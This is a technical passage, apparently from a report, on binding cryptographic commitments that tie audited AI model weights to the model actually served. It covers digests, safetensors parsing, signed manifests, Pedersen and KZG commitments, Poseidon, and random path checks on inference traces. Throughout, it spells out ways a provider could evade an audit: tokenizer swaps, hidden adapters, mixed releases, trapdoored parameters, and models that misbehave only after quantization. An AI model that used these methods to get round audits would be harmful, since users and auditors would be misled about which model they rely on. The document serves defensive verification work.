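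The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives similar advice for encryption and signatures, recommending that systems combine schemes with different mathematical foundations and be designed so that one scheme can be replaced quickly. For model commitments, replacing a hash function quickly mostly requires modest preparation. Each digest should carry the name of its hash function, and the log, the audit report and the verifier's software should have room for more than one digest.

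A publisher should also make new commitments before the old hash function fails. The auditor confirms that the file matches the old digest, computes a digest with the new function and signs a statement linking the two. If this is done while collisions under the old function are still infeasible, the old audit applies to the new digest and no tests need to be repeated.

Replacing a digest with one from a new hash function is harder after the old function has been publicly broken. An older digest in a public log may still be sound, but if the provider already had a secret attack when it published the digest, as Flame's makers did with MD5, it may be holding two matching files and can choose which one to present for rehashing. An auditor who kept a copy of the tested weights can avoid this problem by computing the new digest from that copy. Confidentiality agreements often require auditors to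 delete the weights, though, and those auditors would have been better off signing digests from both hash functions on the day of the audit.

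## What the digest covers: bytes, weights and behaviour

In the binding game, the adversary has to produce two different models with the same digest. A hash function runs on files, so in practice "different" means the bytes differ. Readers of an audit report care more about how the model behaves. Two different files can hold models that behave identically, and a provider can change how its service behaves without changing the weights file.

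A model's *bytes* are the exact contents of its files. Its *weights* are the numbers in those files, along with the name, shape and number format of each array. Its *function* is the rule that turns an input into an output. The table shows how four changes affect each one.

| Change | Bytes of the weights file | Weights | Answers users get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a note to the file | changed | same | same |
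| Reordering neurons | changed | changed | same, apart from rounding |
| Rounding the weights to 4 bits | changed | changed | often changed |
| Replacing the chat template | same | same | often changed |

### One set of weights in several files

Many open models come as safetensors files, a format from the model-hosting company Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Crate safetensors*, a file starts with 8 bytes that give the length of a header. For each table of weights, or *tensor*, the header lists the name, number format, shape, and where the data begins and ends. The data comes after the header.

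The header may end in extra spaces and may contain free-form notes. Adding one space changes the file's SHA-256 digest but none of its weights. This doesn't endanger users, but an honest provider can fail a check just because its software saved the model again.

A more serious problem arises if two programs read different weights from the same bytes. The format forbids listing a name twice, but its documentation warns that some programs may not enforce this. If a file does list a name twice, one program might use the first entry and another the last. The auditor and the server could then load different weights from files with the same digest, even though the hash function worked correctly. They can avoid this by using the same loading software, or software that rejects malformed files.

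### Different weights with the same function

Consider a small network with two inputs, x and y, and two neurons between the inputs and the output:

```
h1     = max(0, 2x − y)
h2     = max(0, x + 3y)
output = 4·h1 − h2
```

With x = 3 and y = 1, h1 is 5, h2 is 6 and the output is 20 − 6 = 14. The file stores the weights as 2, −1, 1, 3, 4, −1. Swapping the two neurons, along with the weights that lead out of them, changes the file to 1, 3, 2, −1, −1, 4. This changes the digest, but the output is still −6 + 20 = 14. The outputs also match for every other input, because both versions add the same two terms.

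A layer of 1,000 neurons has 1000! possible orders, a number with 2,568 digits. In a network like this one, doubling all the weights that lead into a neuron and halving those that lead out also leaves the function unchanged. *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (Russinovich, Cai and Salem, 2024) mentions earlier work that identified a model using invariances in transformers, the usual design for language models. On real hardware, reordering the neurons can slightly change the output, because computers round as they add and the order of the additions affects the rounding.

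A mismatch between digests doesn't show that two models behave differently, but a verifier should still reject the model, since the provider could be serving anything. An honest provider that reorders neurons to make a model run faster therefore needs a new audit, or evidence linking the new file to the audited one. A digest of the function itself would avoid this problem, but computing it would require a way to reduce all equivalent networks to one standard form. Sorting the neurons would undo a reordering, but nobody has a practical method that covers every equivalent version of a large model.

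### Configuration outside the weights

A language model reads and writes numbers called *tokens*, and the tokenizer converts between tokens and text. Suppose a model decides on visa applications by producing token 17 for "approved" or token 18 for "refused". If the provider swaps those two entries in the tokenizer, every application that the model approves comes out as "refused", as long as the application contains neither word. The weights file is unchanged, so its digest still matches the one in the audit report, and a proof that the audited weights produced token 17 is still valid.

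A *chat template* is the text that a server wraps around each message, for example to mark where the user's turn begins. If a provider puts an instruction in the template, the model receives it with every question. A system prompt has a similar effect. Russinovich and colleagues say that an instruction to start every answer with "ANSWER:" can be enough to make a test of the model's identity fail.

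An adapter can change the model itself while leaving the original weights file alone. In a common design, the server multiplies two thin tables, B and A, and adds the result to a table of weights W:

```
W_used = W + B·A
```

A weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million weights. An adapter made of two matrices, B with 16 columns and A with 16 rows, holds only 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many, but it can change every entry in W. A digest of the original file is the same with or without the adapter.

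Sampling settings can also undermine an audit. At each step the model gives every possible token a probability, and a setting called the *temperature* controls how often the server picks an unlikely one. Suppose that, for a certain question, the model gives a 2% probability to a token that leads to a harmful reply. An auditor who tests at temperature 0, where the server always picks the most likely token, will never see that reply, although it will appear about once in every 50 attempts at temperature 1.

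The auditor should therefore include the tokenizer, template and any adapter in the digest. System prompts and sampling settings often vary between customers, so they fit better in the evidence that comes with each answer. In the enclave design described earlier, for example, the signature covers the system prompt. The audit report must also state which settings the auditor used, so that users can compare them with their own.

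### Joining several parts without ambiguity

When a digest covers several items, simply joining them end to end is unsafe. Kelsey, Chang and Perlner (2016), in *SHA-3 Derived Functions*, a NIST publication, give the example of the pairs ("abc", "d") and ("ab", "cd"), which both become "abcd". Their function TupleHash avoids this by writing the length of each string in front of it:

```
("abc", "d")   →   01 18 61 62 63    01 08 64
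("ab", "cd")   →   01 10 61 62       01 10 63 64
```

These bytes are in hexadecimal, and 61 to 64 stand for the letters a to d. In the first line, 18 is the length of "abc" in bits (24 in decimal), and the 01 before it means that the length takes one byte. A program can split each line back into strings in only one way, so different lists always give the hash function different inputs, even if they differ only by an empty string.

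A sound encoding of model weights records the name, number format, shape and data of each tensor, in a fixed order. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), a security company's draft standard that expired in October 2026, proposes joining "all weight tensors in canonical order" and hashing the result. It does not define the order, and its formula leaves out names, shapes and formats. Two models with the same numbers in tensors of different shapes would therefore have the same weight digest.

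A publisher that hashes whole files can list each file's path and digest in a *manifest*. The manifest needs its own digest. Suppose an auditor has tested two releases of a model, each split into ten weights files, and published all twenty file digests. If the server checks only that each file matches one of the two approved digests for its position, the provider can combine the releases in 2^10, or 1,024, ways, only two of which the auditor has tested. The provider could also leave out a file or add an untested adapter. Checking one digest of the whole manifest prevents this, as long as the server loads every listed file and nothing else.

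### What a signature adds

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard format for signed manifests in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature file separate from the model. The signature file lists the hash of every file in the release, which can include weights, configuration, tokenizer and datasets, and one digital signature covers the whole list.

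Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) describes software that checks a download by verifying the signature, hashing the user's files and comparing the results with the signed list. It can hash files or parts of files but not yet individual tensors, so it would reject a model resaved with the same tensors but a different header. It also skips Git-related files by default. *Model Transfer and Attestation Lifecycle*, by the developer ralphbean, proposes that later statements about a model refer to it by a single root hash, which OMS tools can compute. An audit report could also cite that hash.

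A digest is useful only if the user gets it from a trustworthy place, because someone who replaces a model on a download page can also replace the digest beside it. A signature solves this problem for anyone who knows the publisher's public key or identity. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) calls a named party's attestation to a model's digest an integrity claim. Publishers can manage their own keys or use Sigstore, which ties the signature to an online account and records it in a public log.

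A publisher can sign two models and log both, and a log operator can show different logs to different people unless witnesses check the log. Google, which also worked on the software, therefore overstates what the log does when it writes that the log rules out showing different versions to different people, "so any user would get the exact same model". A user of a served model also never receives the files, so they have nothing to compare with the signed list.

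Signing a digest doesn't make it more binding. The signature covers the list of hashes, so if the files in two releases have the same paths and hashes, one signature is valid for both.

### The hash functions behind a Hugging Face revision

People often identify an open model by its Hugging Face repository and *revision*, a code for one exact version of the files. A branch name such as "main" doesn't identify an exact version, because the publisher can point it at new files at any time.

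Hugging Face's model repositories run on Git, a program that tracks versions of files. Git names files, directories and revisions by their SHA-1 hashes. Weights are too large for an ordinary Git repository, so they are stored separately and the repository contains a short *pointer file*. According to Hugging Face's *Xet History & Overview*, the pointer includes the weights file's SHA-256 digest and size. The company's newer storage system, Xet, keeps both the digest and the size.

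```
revision —SHA-1→ directory —SHA-1→ pointer file —SHA-256→ weights
                           —SHA-1→ small files, such as the configuration
```

The revision leads to the pointer through SHA-1, so the SHA-256 digest at the end doesn't make the revision more binding than SHA-1. LWN, a news site that covers Linux, makes the same point about Git repositories in general. Small files don't have the SHA-256 step. Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* explains that downloaded copies of files tracked directly by Git are named by their SHA-1 hashes, while large files are named by their SHA-256 hashes. The small files usually include the model's configuration and often its chat template, which can change the model's behaviour.

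A pinned revision still protects users well against an outside host, which would need to find a second preimage for SHA-1. It gives much weaker protection against a publisher that prepares two versions with the same hash, since a SHA-1 collision costs at most tens of thousands of dollars. Since version 2.13, Git has used a hardened form of SHA-1 that resists the collision attack published in 2017. Git's documentation still calls SHA-1 weak and says Git needs collision resistance.

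Git's developers chose SHA-256 as the replacement in 2018, but the move isn't complete. The project plans to make it the default for new repositories in Git 3.0, which has no release date. Some developers oppose the plan. In *Git 3.0's upcoming SHA-256 default will be a costly mistake*, Chacon (2026) argues that the change will be enormously expensive and bring no real benefit.

An auditor can avoid relying on Git's SHA-1 hashes by publishing the SHA-256 digest of a complete manifest alongside the revision. Tinfoil also starts from a pinned revision, but packs the files in a fixed layout before computing its Merkle root.

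### Lower-precision copies

A 4-bit copy of a model has a different digest from the 16-bit original. A 16-bit weight can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit weight only 16, so an average of 4,096 original values round to each 4-bit value, ignoring the scaling factors that 4-bit formats also store. Many different originals can therefore produce the same copy, so the copy's digest doesn't identify the original.

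To apply an audit of the original to the copy, a user needs evidence that the copy was made from that original by a known conversion, and that the conversion preserved whatever the auditor tested.

An enclave can provide evidence of a converted model's origin by performing the conversion and signing the digests of both the original and the converted model. Schnabl and colleagues do this in their prepare step and suggest using the same step for fine-tuning. If the original is public and the conversion always gives the same result, anyone can repeat it and compare digests without an enclave.

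It is harder to show that the two models behave alike. In tests by Schnabl and colleagues, the 4-bit and 16-bit models gave toxic answers at almost the same rate, but the 4-bit model's summaries scored 0.47 for similarity to reference summaries, against 0.58 for the 16-bit model. An auditor who had measured only toxicity would have had no reason to expect this gap. Part of it may come from a difference in how much text each model could take in.

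Those conversions were honest, but Sharif cites research on models that seem harmless at full precision and misbehave after conversion, with a reported success rate of 88.7%. A signed conversion record wouldn't reveal such a fault, because the conversion is genuine and the fault was already latent in the original model.

Under Sharif's draft, the party that converts a model also records the largest error and the mean squared error in each layer, so that verifiers can reject unusually high values. This might expose crude tampering, but it limits only how far the weights move, and a small change in the weights can still cause a large change in behaviour. The draft's sample record is also impossible. It gives a largest error of 0.0012 and a mean squared error of 0.00003, but the mean squared error can't exceed the square of the largest error, which is about 0.0000014.

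The simplest solution is to audit the copy that users will actually get.

### Hashes and fingerprints for related models

Some researchers use "model hash" to mean a tool with nearly the opposite purpose. It is meant to let developers recognise a stolen model even after the thief has fine-tuned or compressed it, so it has to treat related models as a match.

Yang and Chen (2025), in *Lightweight CNN Model Hashing with Higher-Order Statistics and Chaotic Mapping*, designed such a hash for image-recognition networks. It divides the larger weights into segments and measures how lopsided and how heavy-tailed the distribution in each segment is. It then combines these measurements with features of the network's structure to make a short code. If D is the distance between two codes and τ is a chosen threshold, the aim is:

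```
pirated copy:       D < τ
unrelated model:    D > τ
```

A hash that meets this aim can't be binding, because anyone can fine-tune a model slightly and obtain a different model that still matches. Yang and Chen present a second hash, based on the average of each block of weights, for finding where a model has been altered. They report an average accuracy of about 99.9% in locating the changes. That figure is for the alterations in their experiments and doesn't show that the hash is secure against an adversary who chooses both models.

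A *behavioural fingerprint* identifies a model by its answers instead. The owner trains the model to give particular replies to secret prompts, then sends those prompts to a service suspected of running the model. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) added 24,576 prompt-reply pairs to Llama-3.1-8B, about a hundred times as many as earlier methods allowed, without making the model noticeably less useful. The fingerprints persisted after fine-tuning on standard data.

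The owner picks each secret reply at random from k plausible but uncommon candidates. If there are M prompts and the owner claims the model when more than m replies match, then

```
chance of a false claim   ≤   exp( −(2/M) · (m − M/k)² )
```

The main experiments used k = 3. With 100 prompts and a threshold of 60 matches, the bound is about 7 in 10 million, so the owner has a strong case even if fine-tuning has erased more than a third of the fingerprints. Russinovich and colleagues require only two correct replies out of ten. They use SHA-256 to assign replies to prompts, which makes it hard to invent a fingerprint after the fact but doesn't commit anyone to a set of weights.

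This tolerance is useful in an ownership dispute, but it makes fingerprints unsuitable for showing that an audit applies to the model being served. A provider could fine-tune the audited model to behave badly, and the altered model might still pass the fingerprint test.

Fingerprints can also make digests harder to use. Nasery and colleagues suggest that a model's owner give each hosting company a copy with its own fingerprints, to check that the companies keep to their agreements. The copies then have different weights and digests, so a customer of one company can't tell from digests alone whether an audit of another company's copy applies to the one they use.

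## Commitments inside proof systems

A proof of inference has to show that the weights used to produce an answer match the published commitment. If the commitment is a SHA-256 digest of the weights, the proof has to cover the whole hash computation, which can take far more computation than proving the inference.

To make a proof, the provider rewrites the computation as a list of *constraints*, which are equations between whole numbers modulo a large prime. Multiplying an input by a weight takes about one constraint. SHA-256 takes many more because it shuffles and combines single bits, and each of those small operations needs its own equations. Wang (2026) describes *NanoZK*, a system for proving the answers of language models, and gives a figure of about 25,000 constraints for SHA-256. That is roughly the number needed to process one 64-byte piece of data. GPT-2 Small, an old model with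 only 124 million weights, has 3.9 million such pieces at 2 bytes per weight. Hashing it inside a proof would take nearly 100 billion constraints, while Wang puts the model's own computation at just over a billion.

Many systems therefore commit to the weights with the same kind of arithmetic that the proof uses. Proofs then require much less computation, but binding depends on different assumptions, and sometimes on the provider not knowing a secret.

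### Pedersen commitments

These commitments use a *group*, a set of elements that can be multiplied together, such as the points of an elliptic curve. Given a public element g, anyone can compute g^m quickly. In a well-chosen group, nobody knows a feasible way to recover m, the *discrete logarithm*, from g^m on an ordinary computer. A Pedersen commitment to a number m uses two public elements, g and h, and a random number r:

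```
com = g^m · h^r
```

Since h is in the same group, it equals g^s for some s. Anyone who knows s can open the commitment to any number m′, because

```
g^m · h^r = g^(m + s·r)

r′ = r + (m − m′)/s     gives     g^m′ · h^r′ = g^m · h^r
```

The arithmetic in the exponents is modulo q, the size of the group. For a toy example, take the powers of 2 modulo 23, which repeat after 11 steps, so q is 11. Let g = 2 and s = 3, so h = 8. A provider commits to 5 with r = 4, and later claims to have committed to 7:

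```
2^5 · 8^4  =   9 · 2         =  18   (mod 23)
2^7 · 8^7  =  13 · 12 = 156  =  18   (mod 23)
```

Both openings are valid. Conversely, anyone with two openings of one commitment can compute s = (m − m′)/(r′ − r). Breaking binding is therefore exactly as hard as finding the discrete logarithm of h. The group in NanoZK has about 2^255 elements, so the best general method on ordinary computers would take roughly 2^127 steps.

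To commit to a list of weights, the provider uses a separate public element for each one:

```
C = g1^w1 · g2^w2 · … · gn^wn · h^r
```

The provider must not know any relation between these elements. If it knew all their discrete logarithms, the commitment would be no more binding than a weighted sum of the weights, much like the lender's insecure hash function.

Multiplying the commitments to two lists gives a commitment to their sum, so a verifier can combine many claims about the weights into one check. Hash functions don't allow this. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) uses a variant called Hyrax, whose commitments grow with the square root of the number of weights. *zkFinGPT* (2026), which tested existing proof software on financial models, reports a 7.97 MB commitment file for Llama3-8B that took 531 seconds to make. A provider could publish a 32-byte hash of that file, but binding would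 then depend on both the hash function and the hardness of the discrete logarithm problem.

### Polynomial commitments with a secret point

The lender's two models had weights (5, −3, 0) and (2, −3, 3). They can also be written as polynomials:

```
f(X)  = 5 − 3X
f′(X) = 2 − 3X + 3X²
```

Adding up the weights gives the value at X = 1, which is 2 for both polynomials. They agree at only one other point, X = −1. If the digest were the value at a random point that the lender didn't know, the lender would have almost no chance of making two models' digests match. The polynomials for two different 70-billion-weight models can agree at no more than about 2^36 points, out of around 2^254 in a typical system.

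KZG commitments, named after Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg, work this way. A *trusted setup* picks a secret point τ, publishes g, g^τ, g^(τ²) and so on, and deletes τ. With a_k as the polynomial's coefficients, the provider can then compute

```
C = g^f(τ) = g^a0 · (g^τ)^a1 · (g^(τ²))^a2 · …
```

without learning τ. The commitment is one group element, however large the model is.

A proof of inference usually reduces the claims about the weights to the value of a polynomial at one or more random points. To show that f(z) = y, the provider divides f(X) − y by X − z, which leaves no remainder if the claim is true. For f(X) = 5 − 3X and z = 2, the value is −1, and dividing 6 − 3X by X − 2 gives −3. The provider sends π = g^q(τ), where q is the result of the division, and the verifier checks

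```
e(C · g^(−y), g) = e(π, g^(τ − z))
```

Here e is a *pairing*, a function that multiplies exponents without revealing them, so that e(g^a, g^b) = e(g, g)^(ab). The check therefore tests whether f(τ) − y equals q(τ)·(τ − z).

*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) extends this to polynomials in several variables, with a separate secret for each axis of a table of numbers. It bases binding on the *q-strong bilinear Diffie–Hellman* assumption, which says roughly that the published powers don't help anyone compute e(g, g)^(1/(τ + c)) for a number c of their choice. This assumption is stronger than the one for Pedersen commitments, because it fails if discrete logarithms become easy and could conceivably fail even if they don't. Anyone who knows τ can open a commitment to any value at any point other than τ.

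### Who makes the parameters

With either scheme, a provider that generates the parameters itself can keep the secret and give the auditor values that look ordinary. No test of the commitment or the proofs would reveal this, so the verifier has to know where g, h or the powers of τ came from.

For Pedersen commitments, the simple solution is to hash a public phrase with a counter and turn each result into a group element. Anyone can repeat the calculation, and nobody learns the discrete logarithms from it. Proof systems that do this are advertised as needing no trusted setup, but the verifier must still check that the provider used those elements.

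KZG requires the secret, so its users spread it among many people in a *setup ceremony*. Each participant picks a random number, uses it to update every published power, proves that the update was done correctly, and deletes the number. The final τ is the product of everyone's numbers, so one participant who deletes their number is enough to keep the others from reconstructing it. An auditor who contributes to the ceremony before the provider commits therefore doesn't have to trust any of the other participants. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes using the output of a ceremony that more than 75 parties had joined.

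### Merkle trees over encoded weights

The third family uses only hash functions. The provider again treats the weights as a polynomial, but evaluates it at many more points than there are weights and builds a Merkle tree over the results. With n weights and 4n points, two different models give the same value at fewer than n points. Their encodings therefore differ in more than three quarters of the positions, even if the models differ in only one weight. A verifier who checks 64 random positions would miss the difference with probability at most (1/4)^64, or 2^−128.

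The provider might fill the tree with values that don't come from any polynomial, so the proof also has to show that nearly all of them do. Binding depends on this test and on the collision resistance of the hash function. The scheme has no secret to keep from the provider, but each spot check needs its own Merkle path, which makes the proofs longer.

The verifier can compute these hashes outside the proof, so an ordinary function such as SHA-256 will do. Hashing inside the proof, for example to check another proof or to hash the weights again, requires a function that takes fewer constraints. Poseidon, the best-known function designed for this, works directly on numbers modulo a prime. It repeatedly adds constants, raises numbers to a small power and mixes them with a matrix. Hashing two numbers into one takes a few hundred constraints.

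### How well Poseidon has held up

Proofs about Poseidon take little computation because it uses simple equations, but attackers can also try to solve those equations. This makes its design closer to HAWK's clean structure than to SHA-256's deliberate irregularity. The field is also young. Dmitry Khovratovich, one of Poseidon's designers, dates it to about 2016 and says that public scrutiny takes "years, not months" in *Poseidon Initiative 2026* (2026).

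In November 2024 the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, offered $500,000 for research on Poseidon (*Cryptanalysis Bounties and Research Grants*, 2024). Most of the published results concern a test problem called CICO, in which the attacker has to find an input such that chosen parts of the input and output are zero. A solution shows that Poseidon's structure gives an attacker some control, but it doesn't produce a collision. *Breaking Poseidon Challenges with Graeffe Transforms* (Zhao and Ding, 2025) and *Claiming bounties on small scale Poseidon and Poseidon2 instances* (Bak, Bariant and colleagues, 2026) describe attacks on versions with fewer rounds than the real function.

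A common version has 31 rounds and works on 31-bit numbers. Attacks published in 2026 reached 15 rounds for the form of the problem with two constrained numbers, which would take about 2^62 attempts by brute force. They reached 25 rounds in a version with only one of the usual four opening rounds.

Another result, from July 2026, concerns binding more directly. A cryptanalyst produced a complete collision for a Poseidon instance by choosing its mixing matrix after the round constants were fixed, and the matrix passed the prescribed safety checks. This doesn't break instances that use the standard matrix, but a provider shouldn't be free to choose its own matrix, for the same reason that it shouldn't choose h.

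The research institute Simula calls Poseidon's security "currently unclear" in *Strengthening trust in the cryptographic algorithm “Poseidon”*. The forum post *Poseidon2b is secure!* defends one version and argues that nobody can call the family secure or insecure without stating the field, number of rounds, matrices and other settings. Publishers also need to state these settings, because "Poseidon digest" on a model card doesn't identify a hash function. A publisher who can use SHA-256 or SHA-3 has little reason to choose Poseidon for the public digest.

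### What the published systems use

*zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also uses Hyrax, on an elliptic curve called BN254. Qu, Sun and colleagues say the curve provides around 100 bits of security, less than the 128 bits of collision strength that SHA-256 offers. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves whole answers rather than single tokens.

| System | Commits to | Scheme | Reported proving speed |
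|---|---|---|---|
| ZkAudit (2024) | training data and weights | hashes, checked inside proofs that use KZG or a Pedersen-type scheme | 47.5 to 328.3 seconds per image for one training step |
| zkLLM (2024) | weights | Hyrax | under 15 minutes for a 13-billion-weight model |
| zkGPT (2025) | 16-bit integer weights | Hyrax on BN254 | 21.8 seconds for GPT-2 |
| DeepProve (2026) | the model | sum-check and lookup proofs, which work with several schemes | 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 |
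| TensorCommitments (2026) | the model's intermediate results | KZG in several variables | 0.1 seconds for LLaMA2-13B, with only sampled checks |

ZkAudit, the system of Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, depends on two kinds of binding. The first is that of its public commitment to the weights, which can be a hash; they suggest Poseidon. Every later proof hashes the weights again to show that they haven't changed. The second is that of the KZG commitments used in the proofs. If a provider learned the secret behind the KZG setup, it could fake those proofs without finding a hash collision.

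DeepProve uses sum-check proofs, which can be combined with any of the three families of commitment scheme, so a verifier can't infer its assumptions from them. Lagrange, the company that develops DeepProve, describes a "one-time setup" and a commitment that uniquely represents the model. A setup may or may not involve a secret, so a verifier should ask which commitment scheme a particular version uses and who made its parameters.

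TensorCommitments instead commits to the intermediate values that the model computed while producing an answer. The verifier recomputes a sample of them from weights it already has, so it needs another way, such as a file digest, to confirm that those are the audited weights.

### Quantum computers and old commitments

A large quantum computer could find discrete logarithms efficiently, which would break both Pedersen and KZG commitments. Wang acknowledges that NanoZK has this weakness. The system also uses SHA-256, but its security proof needs both SHA-256 to be secure and discrete logarithms to be hard to find.

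No such computer exists yet, but estimates of how large it must be are falling. The Block's *Researchers halve quantum resource benchmark for key operation in Bitcoin, Ethereum attack* (2026) reports a circuit that performs one important step of the attack with 1,151 *logical qubits* (qubits protected against errors). The circuit's benchmark score is less than half of Google's earlier one, though the two groups count resources differently. The estimate is for curves about as large as those in zkGPT and NanoZK.

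Hash functions are much less vulnerable to quantum attacks. The best known quantum method for finding collisions would need about 2^85 evaluations for a 256-bit digest, along with an enormous quantum memory. Merkle trees over encoded weights should therefore remain secure if the hash function is sound and the digest is long enough.

The schemes also fail differently over time. Suppose a provider publishes a Pedersen commitment in 2026, and in 2040 a quantum computer finds s. The provider can then open the old commitment to any model, including one that it trained in 2039. With a SHA-256 digest from 2026, even a practical collision attack in 2040 wouldn't allow this, because the provider would need a second preimage. Proofs against the Pedersen commitment that somebody checked and reliably dated before 2040 would still be good evidence, but new ones would be worthless. A provider can limit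 the damage by logging a hash digest of the committed numbers when it publishes the commitment.

Hiding is safer because a Pedersen commitment with a properly random r could equally well contain any list of weights, so even a quantum computer can't extract the secret model from it.

Ordinary computers may also threaten some proof systems. *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reports that on December 6, 2026, the Foundation warned that ordinary computers can attack a cryptographic system used by privacy apps such as Tornado Cash, and urged Tornado Cash users to withdraw their money. The Foundation said Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets are safe. Tornado Cash relies on zero-knowledge proofs, so anyone about to trust a proof of inference should check whether it uses the affected component.

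### Linking the file digest to the proof commitment

Suppose an auditor tests a model and publishes the SHA-256 digest of its weights file. The provider then publishes a Pedersen commitment to a different model that is cheaper to run, claims it is the model the auditor tested, and proves every answer against that commitment. Every proof is valid, and the provider hasn't broken the binding of either commitment. The substitution goes unnoticed because nobody has checked that the two commitments are to the same weights.

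Checking this takes more than comparing two strings. Model weights are usually floating-point numbers, which can represent both very small and very large values, while most proof systems work with whole numbers. ZkAudit multiplies each weight by a scale factor and rounds the result. With a factor of 4,096, the weights 0.01234 and 0.0125 both become 51. The two published values for a model W are then

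```
d = SHA-256(W)                      the audited file
c = Com(round(4096 · W); r)         the weights in the proof
```

Many different files round to the same weights, so even a perfectly binding c can't identify the original file. The scale factor must also be public and fixed, because the integer 51 stands for a different weight under another factor.

The conversion can have little effect on a model's average performance. Qu and colleagues found that it raised GPT-2's perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts text, from 29.3 to 29.5, 41.3 to 41.7 and 48.4 to 48.7 on three collections of text. The details of the arithmetic can matter far more. When Waiwitlikhit and colleagues changed how a small image classifier rounded the results of divisions, its accuracy rose from 59.1% to 70.4%. The record of the conversion therefore has to include the rules for calculating with the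 weights. Average scores like these also can't rule out a rare fault that appears only after rounding.

An auditor who has the weights can link d to c directly. The auditor checks the file against d, applies the published conversion, recomputes c using the provider's random number r, and signs a statement containing both values. If the weights must stay secret from the auditor, an enclave can perform these steps instead.

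A provider can also prove the link cryptographically, by showing that it knows weights W and a number r that satisfy both equations above. This puts SHA-256 back inside the proof, but only once per model instead of once per answer. For a 140 GB file, it would still take about 55 trillion constraints at Wang's rate. A publisher could avoid most of that work by hashing the original weights with a proof-friendly function, but users would then depend on that function's security. NanoZK publishes a Merkle root of the weights, and each proof checks the relevant part against it. Since NanoZK never runs SHA-256 inside a proof, that tree must use another hash function, and its root can't be compared with an ordinary SHA-256 file digest.

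The link is unnecessary if the audit and the answers use the same commitment from the start. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a protocol in which the provider commits to a version of a model and then proves that version's result on an evaluation the auditor chose. Later proofs of inference could refer to the same commitment. The provider would also have to send users the whole-number model's answers. If it serves the floating-point original because that runs faster, the two models will sometimes choose different words, and the proof will then be for an answer the user never received.

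## How systems tie an answer to the committed weights

A provider can publish a binding digest but answer every question with a cheaper model instead of the committed weights. A full proof of inference would rule this out, but for a large model it can take minutes of computation per answer. Several systems from 2026 need much less computation because they check only part of the work, and another relies on trusted hardware to check the weights as they load. All of them need a binding digest, and each also depends on something else, such as a statistical test or the maker of a chip.

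### Opening one path through the network

A neural network computes its answer layer by layer. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, adds them up and applies a simple function φ. The result is the neuron's *activation*:

```
a_j = φ( w_1j·a_1 + w_2j·a_2 + … )
```

The list of all activations for one question is the *trace*. The protocol of Anchuri and colleagues checks a small, random part of it:

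1. The verifier holds a commitment to the weights, C_M.
2. The provider runs the model on the question and sends the answer, along with a second commitment, C_trc, to the trace.
3. The verifier sends a random number.
4. This number selects a path that starts at one output neuron, moves to one of the neurons feeding into it, and continues back to the input. For each neuron on the path, the provider opens its activation, the activations that feed into it, and the weights on those connections.
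5. The verifier checks the openings against C_M and C_trc and recomputes each neuron on the path. It accepts only if every activation matches.

In the small two-neuron network from earlier, for example, the committed weights give h1 = max(0, 2x − y), h2 = max(0, x + 3y) and an output of 4·h1 − h2. For x = 3 and y = 1, the activations are 5 and 6 and the output is 14. Suppose the provider instead runs a model in which h2 = max(0, x + 2y). The provider gets 5 for both neurons, answers 15 and commits to that trace.

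The verifier first recomputes the output from the opened activations and gets 4·5 − 5 = 15, which matches. The path then continues through h1 or h2 with equal chance. If it goes through h1, the committed weights give 2·3 − 1 = 5, and the false answer passes. If it goes through h2, they give 3 + 3·1 = 6 instead of 5, and the verifier rejects.

C_M is binding, so the provider can't open a weight as 2 if it committed to 3. C_trc is also binding, which prevents the provider from changing the activation of h2 to 6 once it knows the path. The provider must commit to the trace before the verifier sends the random number, because otherwise it could adjust the activations to suit the path.

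Anchuri and colleagues found that checking one random neuron anywhere in the network, though simpler than checking a path, doesn't work well. The activations of two related models tend to differ mainly in the later layers, so a check on an early layer will probably pass. A path includes a neuron from every layer and ends at the input, which the verifier already knows.

The path check is fast. For Llama-2-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights, committing to the trace took 5.8 milliseconds on a desktop computer with one GPU, and verification took 12.44 milliseconds. On the same machine, the zkLLM proof system took 388.3 seconds to prove an answer and 2.36 seconds to verify it. The path check's proof is larger, at about 3.4 MB compared with 183 kB for zkLLM, because the verifier doesn't have the model and the provider has to send the weights along the path.

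Those weights arrive in the clear, so a provider with a secret model reveals a little of it at every check. The researchers suggest wrapping the path in a zero-knowledge proof, which should still take much less work than proving the whole computation. The verifier also has to take part live, by sending the random number. In many protocols the provider can derive this number from a hash of its own commitment, but how to do that safely here is still an open problem. Without a live verifier, a check that often misses a cheat is risky because the provider could keep trying until it got a path that passed.

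### How much a path check catches

The guarantee depends on what a dishonest provider may do. Anchuri and colleagues define three levels:

- *Other-model soundness* covers a provider that runs a different model and commits to that model's real trace.
- *Strong other-model soundness* covers a provider that gives a different model's answer but may invent the trace.
- *Full soundness* covers a provider that may give any answer and invent any trace.

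At each level, an answer that is far from the correct one should pass with probability at most ε. For other-model soundness, the paper proves that

```
ε  ≤  ε_sep + ε_tst
```

Here ε_sep is the chance that two models give clearly different answers but have similar traces, and ε_tst is the chance that the path check misses traces that do differ. Nobody can yet derive either number from theory, so the researchers ran experiments.

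They began with ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights. One copy learned to tell dogs from cats, and the other dogs from squirrels. The researchers ran both on 3,522 photographs of dogs and tried 50 random paths per photograph, 176,100 in all. On each path they measured how far the second copy's activations pushed the result of the first copy's weights from its proper value. The average deviation along a path was never below 0.070, even though both copies were good at recognising dogs. Two classifiers trained for the same task on different dog photographs were also easy to separate, with a minimum of 0.081.

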